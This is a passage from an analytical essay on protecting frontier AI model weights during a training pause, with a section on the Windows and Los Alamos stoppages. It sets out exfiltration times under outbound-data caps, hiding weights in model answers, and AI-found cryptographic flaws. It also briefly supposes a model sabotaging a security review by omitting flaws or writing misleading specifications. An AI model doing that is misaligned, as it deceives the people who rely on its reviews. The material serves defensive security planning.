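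Chips are the clearest case of fixed lead time. A manufacturer has to include the security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A lab that asks later must wait for another generation of chips. A training pause doesn't change the manufacturer's schedule, and a lab that buys fewer chips while it pauses may lose some influence over the next design. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

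A lab can hire more investigators to vet its staff, but some obstacles are outside its control. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees, and nobody has settled what counts as equivalent screening for people from other countries. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's checks are enough against this attacker. If they are right, the lab needs the government's cooperation and possibly a new law, and assigning more people to the work would do little to make a legislature act sooner.

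Research on detecting poisoned data has no schedule. The draft requires labs to isolate incoming data and fund that research, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and a breakthrough may not come. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

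A training pause would make poisoned data a less urgent problem until training resumes, because a lab takes in less data when it is not training a large model. *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that incoming traffic is much harder to restrict than outgoing traffic because labs need to bring in training data, and that once a lab has reasonable security, sabotage would be far easier than theft. A pause that ended when the weights were safe could therefore leave the lab vulnerable to poisoned data.

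Much of the slow work does not require a pause. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because a lab doesn't have to deploy them yet. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* gives some examples. A lab could run extra network cables through its building now and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could also find out which websites they rely on, then look for offline substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia.

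A short pause helps a lab most if it has placed its orders early. If a shielded building takes two years, a lab that wants to spend a six-month pause moving in has to order the building two years before the pause begins.

### How long an outbound limit holds

Anyone can calculate roughly what the cap on outbound data achieves, which is unusual among these measures. Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to set a cap low enough to make theft infeasibly slow, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

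At a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief using the whole connection would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits). Thieves may be able to compress the weights considerably if they accept some loss of quality, and a copy a tenth of the size would take about 18.5 days.

| Cap on outbound data | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
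| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 185 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 5 years |

A lab that bases its cap on the full file size could thus overestimate its protection by a factor of ten. It would be safer to base the cap on the smallest copy still worth stealing, though the lab can only estimate that size.

A tighter cap would hinder people who mostly read text less than one might expect. At 10 kilobits per second, an enclave can send out a 3,000-character page every 2.4 seconds, or 36,000 pages a day. That might be enough for a few hundred researchers, but not for the users the standard is mainly designed for, thousands of AI agents that produce code, logs and measurements around the clock.

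Thiergart and colleagues offer several ways to stay under the cap. A lab could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, send summaries of results instead of raw data, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The protected model could also write only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out. These options all assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Where they aren't, the lab needs other controls. The cap also doesn't protect the encrypted drives, so the staff and their escorts have to guard those.

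In normal times, a thief who needs six months to copy a model ends up with an old one. If the whole frontier has paused, the model will still be among the best in the world when the copying finishes. A lab should therefore want a lower cap on outbound data during a general pause than before it. A lower cap would probably also be easier to work under, because less research means less data needs to leave.

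*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) deals with a model that is still serving customers, which is harder to defend. Such a service sends out so much text that a very low cap on outgoing data is impractical, and someone who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The paper's defence is to check whether the answers are the ones the model would have given.

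A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server that has the seed can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Even answers nobody has tampered with sometimes come out slightly different because of the hardware and software, so the server has to allow some mismatch, and a thief can hide information only within that allowance. Checking takes less computing time than writing the answer did, because the server can process the finished text all at once.

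Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on openly available models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the information that could escape unnoticed to under 0.5%, which slows a thief by a factor of at least 200. They estimate that covertly stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about 1 terabyte of data a day would take more than 200 days, up from about one day.

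The practical burden is harder to judge, because the paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. The method is meant mainly to help labs move from SL3 to SL4, and it does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

If a lab used both defences, their effects would multiply. With a cap of 1 megabit per second and a 200-fold slowdown, stealing even the compressed copy would take about ten years. This holds only if everything that leaves is model output the checker can verify, which is roughly true of a customer service but not of a research enclave that also sends out measurements. The method needs software and some separate servers but no new kind of chip, so a pause of months could probably advance it.

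### Hardware that guards the weights

Chips that kept the weights secret from everyone, including the people running the data centre, would reduce the need for many of these precautions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated while processing it, came fourth in importance. A tamper-proof module for holding model weights came eighth.

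Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how hard the work is and how much others are already doing. Only 14 people were at the workshop that scored the priorities, but the pattern fits measures whose lead times a single lab can do little to shorten.

Confidential computing is the nearer of the two. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the servers that answer customers' requests. Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in daily use. Most of the effort so far has gone into protecting models while they run, although training exposes equally sensitive material. Gekker and colleagues recommend working with existing chips and propose shared tools for managing encryption keys, a common format for attestation, and measurements of how much the protection slows a model down. A pause could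 help with this work because it is mostly engineering, and chips that would otherwise train the next model could run the tests.

Thiergart and colleagues call for more than today's chips offer and describe two possible routes. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator does not have to trust the main processor, which would need a manufacturer's cooperation. In the second, the lab restricts its accelerators to a fixed set of larger operations that it has verified cannot leak data, singly or in combination. This requires no new chip but makes the lab's own software more complicated. A pausing lab could start on the second route immediately, though it is uncertain whether it would suit training.

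The tamper-proof module is further off. Nevo wants American research agencies to fund hardware that withstands physical and side-channel attacks, for both individual chips and whole clusters. His target is at least level 5 on the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity, roughly the stage at which the parts work together in a realistic setting. He also proposes that the government release some anti-tamper technology it has kept to itself and set up places where testers can attack AI hardware.

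Even if all of that went well, somebody would then have to design, manufacture and install a product. A one-year pause would probably end long before such a module reached a data centre.

### The cost to research, and when to pay it

The main argument for linking SL5 to a pause is that SL5 slows research, so a lab loses least by adopting it when research has already slowed. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes several causes of the slowdown. Researchers wait for permission to run experiments and use tools. They can export little data, because it might reveal something about the weights. They have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, see fewer results from other teams and may not be able to use the newest model to speed up their own work.

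Nobody has measured how much research a lab would lose by switching to SL5, but the loss depends on when it switches. Suppose the switch cuts a lab's research output by 30% for six months. At full speed, the lab loses the equivalent of 1.8 months of research. If a pause has already slowed its research to a third of the usual pace, it loses 0.6 months. If the pause also covers its rivals, the lab doesn't fall behind them while its staff learn the new system.

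This is a good argument for making the switch during a pause, but it doesn't apply to the years afterwards. Once research returns to full speed, the restrictions will hold up more work each day, and a lab whose rivals work without them has a reason to relax them.

The argument is also weaker if the pause is meant for safety research. The Apollo researcher thinks strict security may slow safety work even more than capabilities work, because much of safety work involves probing the most powerful model available and looking for weaknesses in the controls around it. Both require wide access to the model, which SL5 takes away. A lab that tried to secure its weights and do safety research in the same six months would have to choose which researchers could still access the weights. The researcher still considers the slowdown a small sacrifice for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm.

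A more practical objection is that a security system a lab installs during a quiet period has not faced the demands of full-scale training, and may fail when they return. The same researcher predicts that if a security team simply announced a finished SL5 system and told everyone to use it, the system would collapse under requests from staff who could no longer do their jobs. Replacing outside software with the lab's own tools creates a related problem, because new tools have had few users and are likely to contain undiscovered flaws.

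A pause could easily hide such trouble, because staff would change less code, bring in less outside data and have no large training run to rescue. When training restarted, an engineer whose run was failing would have to wait for someone to test and sign each fix while thousands of expensive chips stood idle. The pressure to grant exceptions would be intense, and each exception could give an attacker a way in.

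The obvious answer to the objection is to test the system under load before relying on it. MATS, a research training programme, reports in its profile *Lisa Thiergart* that her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. Nevo also wants small pilot facilities before anyone builds at full scale, but his pilots would run finished models and would not support the long initial training runs that the objection is mostly about.

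During the pause, a lab could rehearse under more realistic conditions by retraining one of its older models inside a weight enclave. The resulting model would be no more capable than those the lab already had, so the rehearsal need not break the terms of the pause. It would show whether engineers can repair a large run under the signing rules, whether the outbound cap lets them see enough to diagnose problems, and how many exceptions they ask for. But it would also use a lot of computing power to make a model the lab doesn't need.

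## AI-written security proofs and AI-found flaws in cryptography

During a pause in training, a lab could use its finished models, and the chips meant for training the next one, to improve its own defences. In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved security properties of well over a hundred pieces of widely used software. They also found weaknesses in the cryptography that a lab's defences depend on. But attackers can download models that are only some months behind the best. Whether AI would shorten a security pause depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

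### What a security proof establishes

Formal verification proves that a statement about a program holds for every input, while ordinary testing runs the program on only some inputs and looks for failures. An engineer first writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the machine, which defines what each instruction does. The proof often relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If a program reads a list of 100 entries, the invariant might be that its position never goes past entry 100, so it can't read memory beyond the list. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

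Formal verification used to cost too much for nearly all software. The standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year, a program with 200,000 lines of code would take 460 person-years.

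Language models can now write much of the proof, and nobody has to trust them to get it right because, as Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025), the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. This makes the work unusually suitable for a lab that doubts its own models. A model sabotaging an ordinary security review could leave out a flaw, but it could not get a false proof past a sound checker. It could still propose a misleading specification, so people would have to read the specification themselves.

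Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. They turned these tests into claims that the program would not crash on any input under 64 MB, and Claude proved the claims. An input of that size has about 512 million bits, so testing could never cover every possibility.

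Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. It also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

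The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. They also cover only 239 specific test entry points, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They guarantee nothing about a program that calls the same library in some other way.

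RISC-V is a simple processor design, and most servers use x86 or ARM chips. The security firms Zellic and V12 started on x86 in mid-September 2026, combining frontier models with expert guidance, and published a first proof about six weeks later. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates the extra difficulty with a routine that compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version Leip examined takes 14 instructions, while the x86 version his team worked with takes 316. Their proof covers a single-threaded program on one processor model, which falls far short of covering a busy server in an AI data centre.

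### Which of a lab's defences a proof could cover

Proofs suit small programs that guard an important boundary. The draft SL5 standard includes several, such as the software that checks signatures on code, the device that caps outbound data and the system that screens incoming files. A memory error in the screening system could let a malicious file take over the machine inspecting it, and a no-crash proof would rule out that attack. For a new device, the lab could also choose a simple processor that existing proofs cover, which it can't do for the servers that run its models.

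But a device that caps outbound data could run for years without crashing and still miscount the bytes, so the lab would need a proof that the count is correct. Claude has also written this kind of proof. OpenNET describes one showing that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing the specification, which defines what "correct" means for a program. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but the argument seems right. A byte counter needs a specification of about a page, but nobody has a complete one for the software that trains a model across thousands of chips. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000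 lines as the safer investment, and only with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified version.

Much of weight security lies outside software. A proof won't stop a bribed engineer from approving a malicious program, because the program's signature will be valid. Nor does it cover the physical security of buildings or the vetting of contractors. It doesn't check the chip either, since its model of the machine assumes that each instruction does what the manual describes. Leip's proof also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it, but an attacker with physical access would try to interfere. A program that never crashes can still leak its secrets through the machine's power use.

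All this limits how much AI could shorten a pause. If 40% of a lab's security work is software work and models make it ten times faster, five years of work becomes 3.2 years, with three for everything else and 0.2 for the software. The overall effort multiplier, k, is then about 1.6, and it would be only 1.7 even if models did the software part instantly. In the earlier example, raising k above 1.5 did not shorten the pause further because of lead times, so AI help of this size would shorten the three-year pause by about a year. The 40% and the tenfold speed-up are guesses, but whatever the true figures are, the non-software work limits the overall speed-up.

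If the pause covered internal use, staff could not use the newest model for this work unless the rules made an exception for security.

### The December 2026 disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about flaws in some widely used internet cryptography. Each company had discovered such flaws on its own while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government and see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

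The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. These standards are meant to withstand future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics from the older methods. On 2 December, the NSA called for national security systems to move to them immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to switch critical systems earlier.

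*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods behind most secure web traffic, could be at risk. His advice does not show which methods the companies found to be weak.

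A lab building towards SL5 uses cryptography almost everywhere. The draft standard relies on it for the links between sites, the drives that couriers carry, the signatures on approved code and the chips' reports about what software they are running. Even the paired encryption devices on each link would fail together if both used the same weak algorithm. If a chip has an old signature method built into its circuits, replacing that method might have to wait for the next generation of hardware.

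Changing the algorithm also doesn't protect data that has already been sent. An attacker can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it once a method becomes available. If someone recorded a lab's transfer of weights between sites under an affected algorithm, the switch in 2027 comes too late to protect that copy. A general pause would keep the copy valuable for longer.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, gave early signs of this problem. It presented an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December the problem had reached cryptography that people rely on every day. The HAWK attack also shows that cryptography built on new mathematics can fail, though HAWK is separate from the standards the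 companies are adopting.

The defenders were lucky that the replacement already existed. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already switching to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a later discovery undermined the post-quantum standards too, the labs would have to wait for researchers to agree on something else, and a planned one-year pause could easily be too short.

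The new timetable also suggests that labs can speed up security work sharply when they face a specific threat. If "several years" meant three, the companies now plan to finish in about seven months, roughly five times faster. The old date probably reflected low priority more than the amount of work, though, and no company has yet met the new one. The companies did not make the change conditional on a pause in training.

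At least two companies already have a model that can find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, and both have tightened security around their most capable models. Such a model is an obvious target for intelligence services. If it warrants SL5 protection, the time left before a training pause comes too late (D) is already zero. Notes on the weaknesses it finds also need protection, and a cap on outbound data would not stop someone from stealing a few pages.

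### How far behind the attackers' tools are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and use it without supervision. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared such models with closed ones for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

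Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and the fix shows a careful reader where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Each attack cost about $1,000.

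This is awkward for defenders who use AI to find bugs, because every fix they publish gives attackers a hint they can use until users install it. An air-gapped lab will tend to install fixes late because it reviews all incoming software before letting it onto the protected network. The air gap makes the flaws harder to reach in the meantime, but a planted insider or a malicious file could still exploit them.

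If the leading labs stopped training and open-weight developers kept up their pace, attackers would have tools as good as the labs' public models after about half a year. The true gap may be longer, because the comparison covers only released models and the labs have stronger unreleased ones. American agencies also accuse several Chinese developers of distilling American models. If the agencies are right, those developers would have less to learn from once the American models stopped improving. But the most capable states may have their own models and not need to wait for a published one.

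The companies made their cryptography discoveries in "recent months". If the same lag of six or seven months applies, open-weight models would reach this ability around spring or summer 2027, close to when the two companies plan to finish switching. It could take longer, because the discoveries came from unreleased models and nobody has measured the lag for this kind of mathematics. But two companies found weaknesses independently within a short period, which suggests that a third developer with a comparable model could too.

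### When time favours the defender

Time helps the defender most when the software stays the same. Suppose a lab's systems contain 100 serious flaws, and each month's search finds and fixes 20% of those that remain. After a year, about seven are left. If engineers also introduce five new flaws a month, the number never falls below 25, because at that point the search only removes flaws as fast as engineers add them. A training pause helps because staff change less code. A proof is better than a search because it rules out a whole class of flaw, and the program stays free of that class until somebody changes it. Galois, another verification company, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that such proofs could let defenders stop racing to patch.

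The search for flaws depends on people as well as models. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real. More than two-thirds of the serious findings were still waiting for review. If a pause freed engineers from other work, they could shorten that queue.

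When companies first ran automated testing tools (fuzzers) at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Anthropic notes that attackers did, but that fuzzers are now a central part of defence. This precedent is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but less so for a pause of a year or two, which might fall entirely within the period when attackers benefit. After a wave of critical disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the rise in reported vulnerabilities would take a long time to level off.

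Attackers benefit as time passes wherever old systems stay in use. In September, Sanabria (2026) guessed in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that ordinary criminals had little need for AI to find new flaws, because flaws that were years old still worked well for them. Fixes for old flaws often exist, but the victims haven't installed them. A lab can replace its own software, but the contractors and suppliers it depends on may still be using the old cryptography long after the lab has switched.

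The earlier calculation can include a moving target. Let g be the extra work that attackers' progress creates each year, in years of work at the present level of effort. The work condition D + kP ≥ S then becomes

D + kP ≥ S + g(D + P)

and the pause must last at least (S − D + gD)/(k − g) years, or L − D years if that is longer. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before: five years of work, two years until the dangerous model and a longest lead time of four years.

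| Effort during the pause (k) | Fixed target (g = 0) | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 4.7 years | 8 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2.7 years |

Raising k from 1 to 1.5 saves one year if the target is fixed, and four years if attackers add half a year of work every year. If attackers added work as fast as the lab completed it (g = k), the lab would never catch up, however long the pause lasted.

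A lab that uses AI well probably gains more than its attackers do, at least at first, because it can choose which programs guard its weights, prove properties of them and discard whatever it can't secure, while an attacker has to take the system as it is. But during a pause this advantage would shrink, because the lab's models would stay the same while the attackers' models improved. The lab should therefore write the proofs and change its cryptography in the first six months, while construction and vetting, which AI can hardly speed up, are already under way.

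## Two earlier stoppages for security: Windows in 2002 and Los Alamos in 2004

A pause improves security only if the organisation spends the time on security. AI companies' stoppages have been too short and recent to show whether a pause would improve theirs, but two older cases have a longer record. Microsoft halted development of Windows for about two months in early 2002 to look for security flaws. It changed how it builds software and has kept to the change for two decades. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons, suspended almost all its work in July 2004 after two classified computer disks were reported missing. It had another serious breach a little over two years later.

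### The Windows halt

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the decision to a series of attacks on its customers, including Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent all employees a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. His reason was commercial, since Microsoft was staking its future on a new software platform called .NET. Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) quotes his warning that without trust people would not be willing or able to use the company's other work. The Register printed the memo with an introduction suggesting it might be a "PR smokescreen".

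Preparations began before the memo. In November and December 2001, a team of 1,000 to 2,000 people was finishing the part of .NET that runs programs. They stopped all other work until they thought it was secure enough to ship. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described what followed to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. His group used the .NET stoppage as a model, drew up a plan for Windows in December and got senior managers to approve it. In January they wrote training materials and built a database to make sure an individual developer signed off on each file in Windows. About four people then trained 8,500 people in a week, in a room that held about 950.

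From 1 February, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. They began with threat models, which set out what an attacker could want from each part of the system, how the attacker might reach it and what would prevent that. They used these models to decide which code to review first. They also attacked the product themselves and looked for features that could be off by default or run with fewer privileges. Although sample code does not run as part of Windows, they gave it top priority because outside developers copy it into their own programs.

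*Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) says the halt lasted two months. In July 2002, Gates told customers that Microsoft had expected it to take 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (Olavsrud, 2002, *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*). Some accounts give larger figures. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) gives 10 to 12 weeks, and MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) mentions $200 million, though that was Microsoft's figure for its Trustworthy Computing investment and may cover more than the halt.

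The $100 million comes to about $11,800 for each of the 8,500 engineers, a rate of roughly $70,000 a year. That looks like little more than pay, so the figure probably leaves out the cost of shipping late. In September 2002 Lipner still expected the new server version of Windows by the end of the year, but it went on sale the following April.

The halt took 8,500 people two months, or about 1,400 person-years, and mainly produced a thorough list of what was wrong. Lipner said that by the end of March his colleagues had made a batch of design changes, had started to fix the flaws they had found and understood what remained to be done. Most of the repairs were made after people returned to normal development.

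Microsoft staggered the stoppages across its products. The teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and several others each stopped for one to two months between March and July, which let a small group of security specialists help one team after another. An AI lab with few such specialists could do the same.

### What it achieved

Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system to benefit. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) compares it with its predecessor, Windows 2000, by the number of security bulletins Microsoft issued in the first year after each release. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives the counts as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%. In an interview that Microsoft (2005) published, Howard said the new system had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities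 in its first year. Its bundled web server had needed one bulletin in two years, for a component not installed by default.

These figures come from the people who ran the programme, and Lipner and Howard themselves said it was too early to draw firm conclusions. The halt also wasn't the only cause of the improvement. According to Microsoft (2003), the company had turned off or reduced more than 30 settings in the new system, so some remaining flaws were harder to reach. Engineers had rebuilt the system with a compiler option that makes many attacks crash the program instead of taking it over. A separate team had also reviewed the system before release.

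Customers with older versions saw less improvement. By mid-September 2002, Thurrott had counted 48 Microsoft security bulletins for the year, on pace to beat the previous year's record of 60. The year's total reached 72, then fell to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. When Windows Server 2003 launched, MCPmag predicted that patching would not ease for several years.

The Blaster worm, a program that spread by itself between Windows computers, followed in August 2003. In *Security Engineering in Windows Vista*, John Lambert (2006) listed it with Code Red and Nimda among the attacks that happened while he was at Microsoft. The number of flaws is a poor measure of safety, because a worm like Blaster needs only one flaw that enough machines share, and someone stealing model weights also needs only one.

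The longest-lasting result was a process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard explained that the work done in a few weeks during the halt belongs in every stage of development. Under the new process, teams write threat models while they design a product, scan the code with automated tools as they write it, and hold a shorter security push near the end. Engineers take security training every year. Two to six months before a product is finished, a central security team that did not help build it does a final review and tells top management how well the product is likely to withstand attack.

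Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* dates the launch of the SDL to July 2004, more than two years after the halt, and Microsoft still described it as fundamental 20 years later. Lipner and Howard thought the original stoppages would have been much harder without active support from senior management, because the stoppages seriously disrupted the teams' plans and schedules.

Pausing to review old code has some use even when a permanent security process is in place. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing*, an article for developers, calls the age of code the best single indicator of how many vulnerabilities it is likely to contain, and says the security push exists to make teams examine old code. An AI lab's own code is mostly recent, but much of the software it depends on is older.

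### The Los Alamos stand-down

Los Alamos had already gone through a smaller stoppage. In December 2003, after ten disks went missing, the University of California, which ran the laboratory for the government, told it to suspend certain operations while staff retrained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. On 7 July 2004, staff reported two more disks missing. A laser partially blinded a student on 14 July, and on 16 July the director, Pete Nanos, halted everything except critical activities.

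The fullest account is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Managers told GAO they were responding to a trend as well as to the two incidents. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental events in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Officials also believed that employees in both July cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover it up. Nanos called the rule-breakers "cowboys", CBS News reported.

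The disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for disks that were never made, and the responsible employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) noted that the press was reporting this by mid-August, and an Energy Department report confirmed it in January 2005. But the false alarm had exposed a weakness, because a nuclear weapons laboratory had needed weeks of searching and an FBI investigation to learn whether two of its secret disks existed. An AI lab that could not list every copy of its weights would have the same problem if somebody claimed to have stolen one.

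### A restart in stages

Laboratory managers and federal officials sorted 384 activities by the harm an accident or security breach could cause. For low-risk work such as administration, each employee had to meet a supervisor, commit to the rules and complete some reading and training. Teams doing riskier work assessed themselves, and a board of senior managers and federal officials checked the results. The laboratory's director and the government's site manager then both had to approve the restart. The most hazardous activities also needed an independent review of their facilities, and anything that used classified disks or drives needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

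| Date | Low risk (341 activities) | Moderate risk (25) | High risk (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2004 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 25 October 2004 | 100% | 83% | 21% |
| 16 December 2004 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 3 February 2005 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 27 May 2005 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most activities were running again within five weeks, but the last took more than ten months to restart. After a pause, an AI lab could restart in the same order, beginning with work that never touches the weights and ending with large training runs.

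The reviews found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and 3,047 (88% of the total) that could wait until afterwards. Like the Windows halt, the stand-down produced a long list of work and left most of it for later.

During the stoppage, urgent projects got exemptions and continued under federal oversight, and some scientists continued their work at other laboratories. Others wrote papers or caught up on safer projects they had put off. The nuclear weapons programmes changed only one major delivery date, but partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to study results. GAO also mentions staff on computer simulations who consistently worked overtime to catch up. If an AI pause allowed similar exemptions, it would delay the next model by less than its official length.

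### What it cost, and who paid

Los Alamos put the cost of the stand-down at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratory, gave an upper limit of $370 million. The laboratory's operating costs were about $2 billion a year, so these figures equal roughly three and ten weeks of spending.

The gap comes mainly from how Los Alamos and NNSA treated units that had partly restarted. GAO gives the example of a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Los Alamos counted $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down once the low-risk work resumed, and $1,000 a day once the moderate-risk work resumed as well. NNSA counted the full $10,000 a day until all work had resumed. Los Alamos also left out most of the cost of administration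 that supported suspended work, which would have raised its estimate to about $155 million.

GAO accepted neither figure, because until January 2005 nobody had recorded the hours people actually spent on the stand-down. Los Alamos said reconstructing them just from October would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. A company that wanted to prove it had used a pause for security would have to start recording its staff's hours on the first day.

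The government reimbursed almost all of the cost but disputed $14.3 million. According to CBS News, it also cut the University of California's management fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, the largest such reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory.

The effect on staff is harder to establish. *Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reports that the laboratory had forced out five employees by September 2004. GAO examined costs, schedules and reimbursement but did not measure morale or resignations.

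### After the restart

Los Alamos greatly improved its control over classified disks and drives. Before the stand-down, it had already cut their number from more than 80,000 to about 35,000. During the stand-down, staff destroyed about 15,000 more and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries, where security specialists at first counted them every day. Frontier labs could do much the same with copies of their weights, as RAND urged.

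Attitudes changed less. Laboratory officials told GAO that the rules were adequate and that staff knew them, but that many staff had long considered the safety precautions too cumbersome and not really necessary. GAO counted at least three serious safety incidents after the stand-down began in which people had not followed procedures. In June 2005, days or weeks after the last activities resumed, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One was hospitalised but did not tell management for seven weeks.

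In October 2006, it emerged that a contract employee had copied classified information to a USB drive and taken it out of the laboratory along with classified documents. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) places this in a series of incidents going back to 1999. It also cites 57 reported incidents in recent years that compromised or may have compromised classified information, 37 of them in the most serious category. In testimony the same year, GAO said the laboratory appeared not to have sustained its security improvements after 2004.

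The breach also suggests that the new controls were too narrow. A daily count of registered disks would not reveal an unregistered private USB drive. Likewise, a lab that has locked up every known copy of its weights still has to stop people from making new ones.

By then, a new contractor, a consortium that included the University of California, had taken over. The stand-down did not cause the change, because the Energy Department had already decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition, as GAO pointed out in January 2008. GAO also found that the annual evaluations that determined the new contractor's fee did too little to reward lasting security. The corrective actions that followed the 2006 breach were due to end in December 2008.

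### Why one lasted longer

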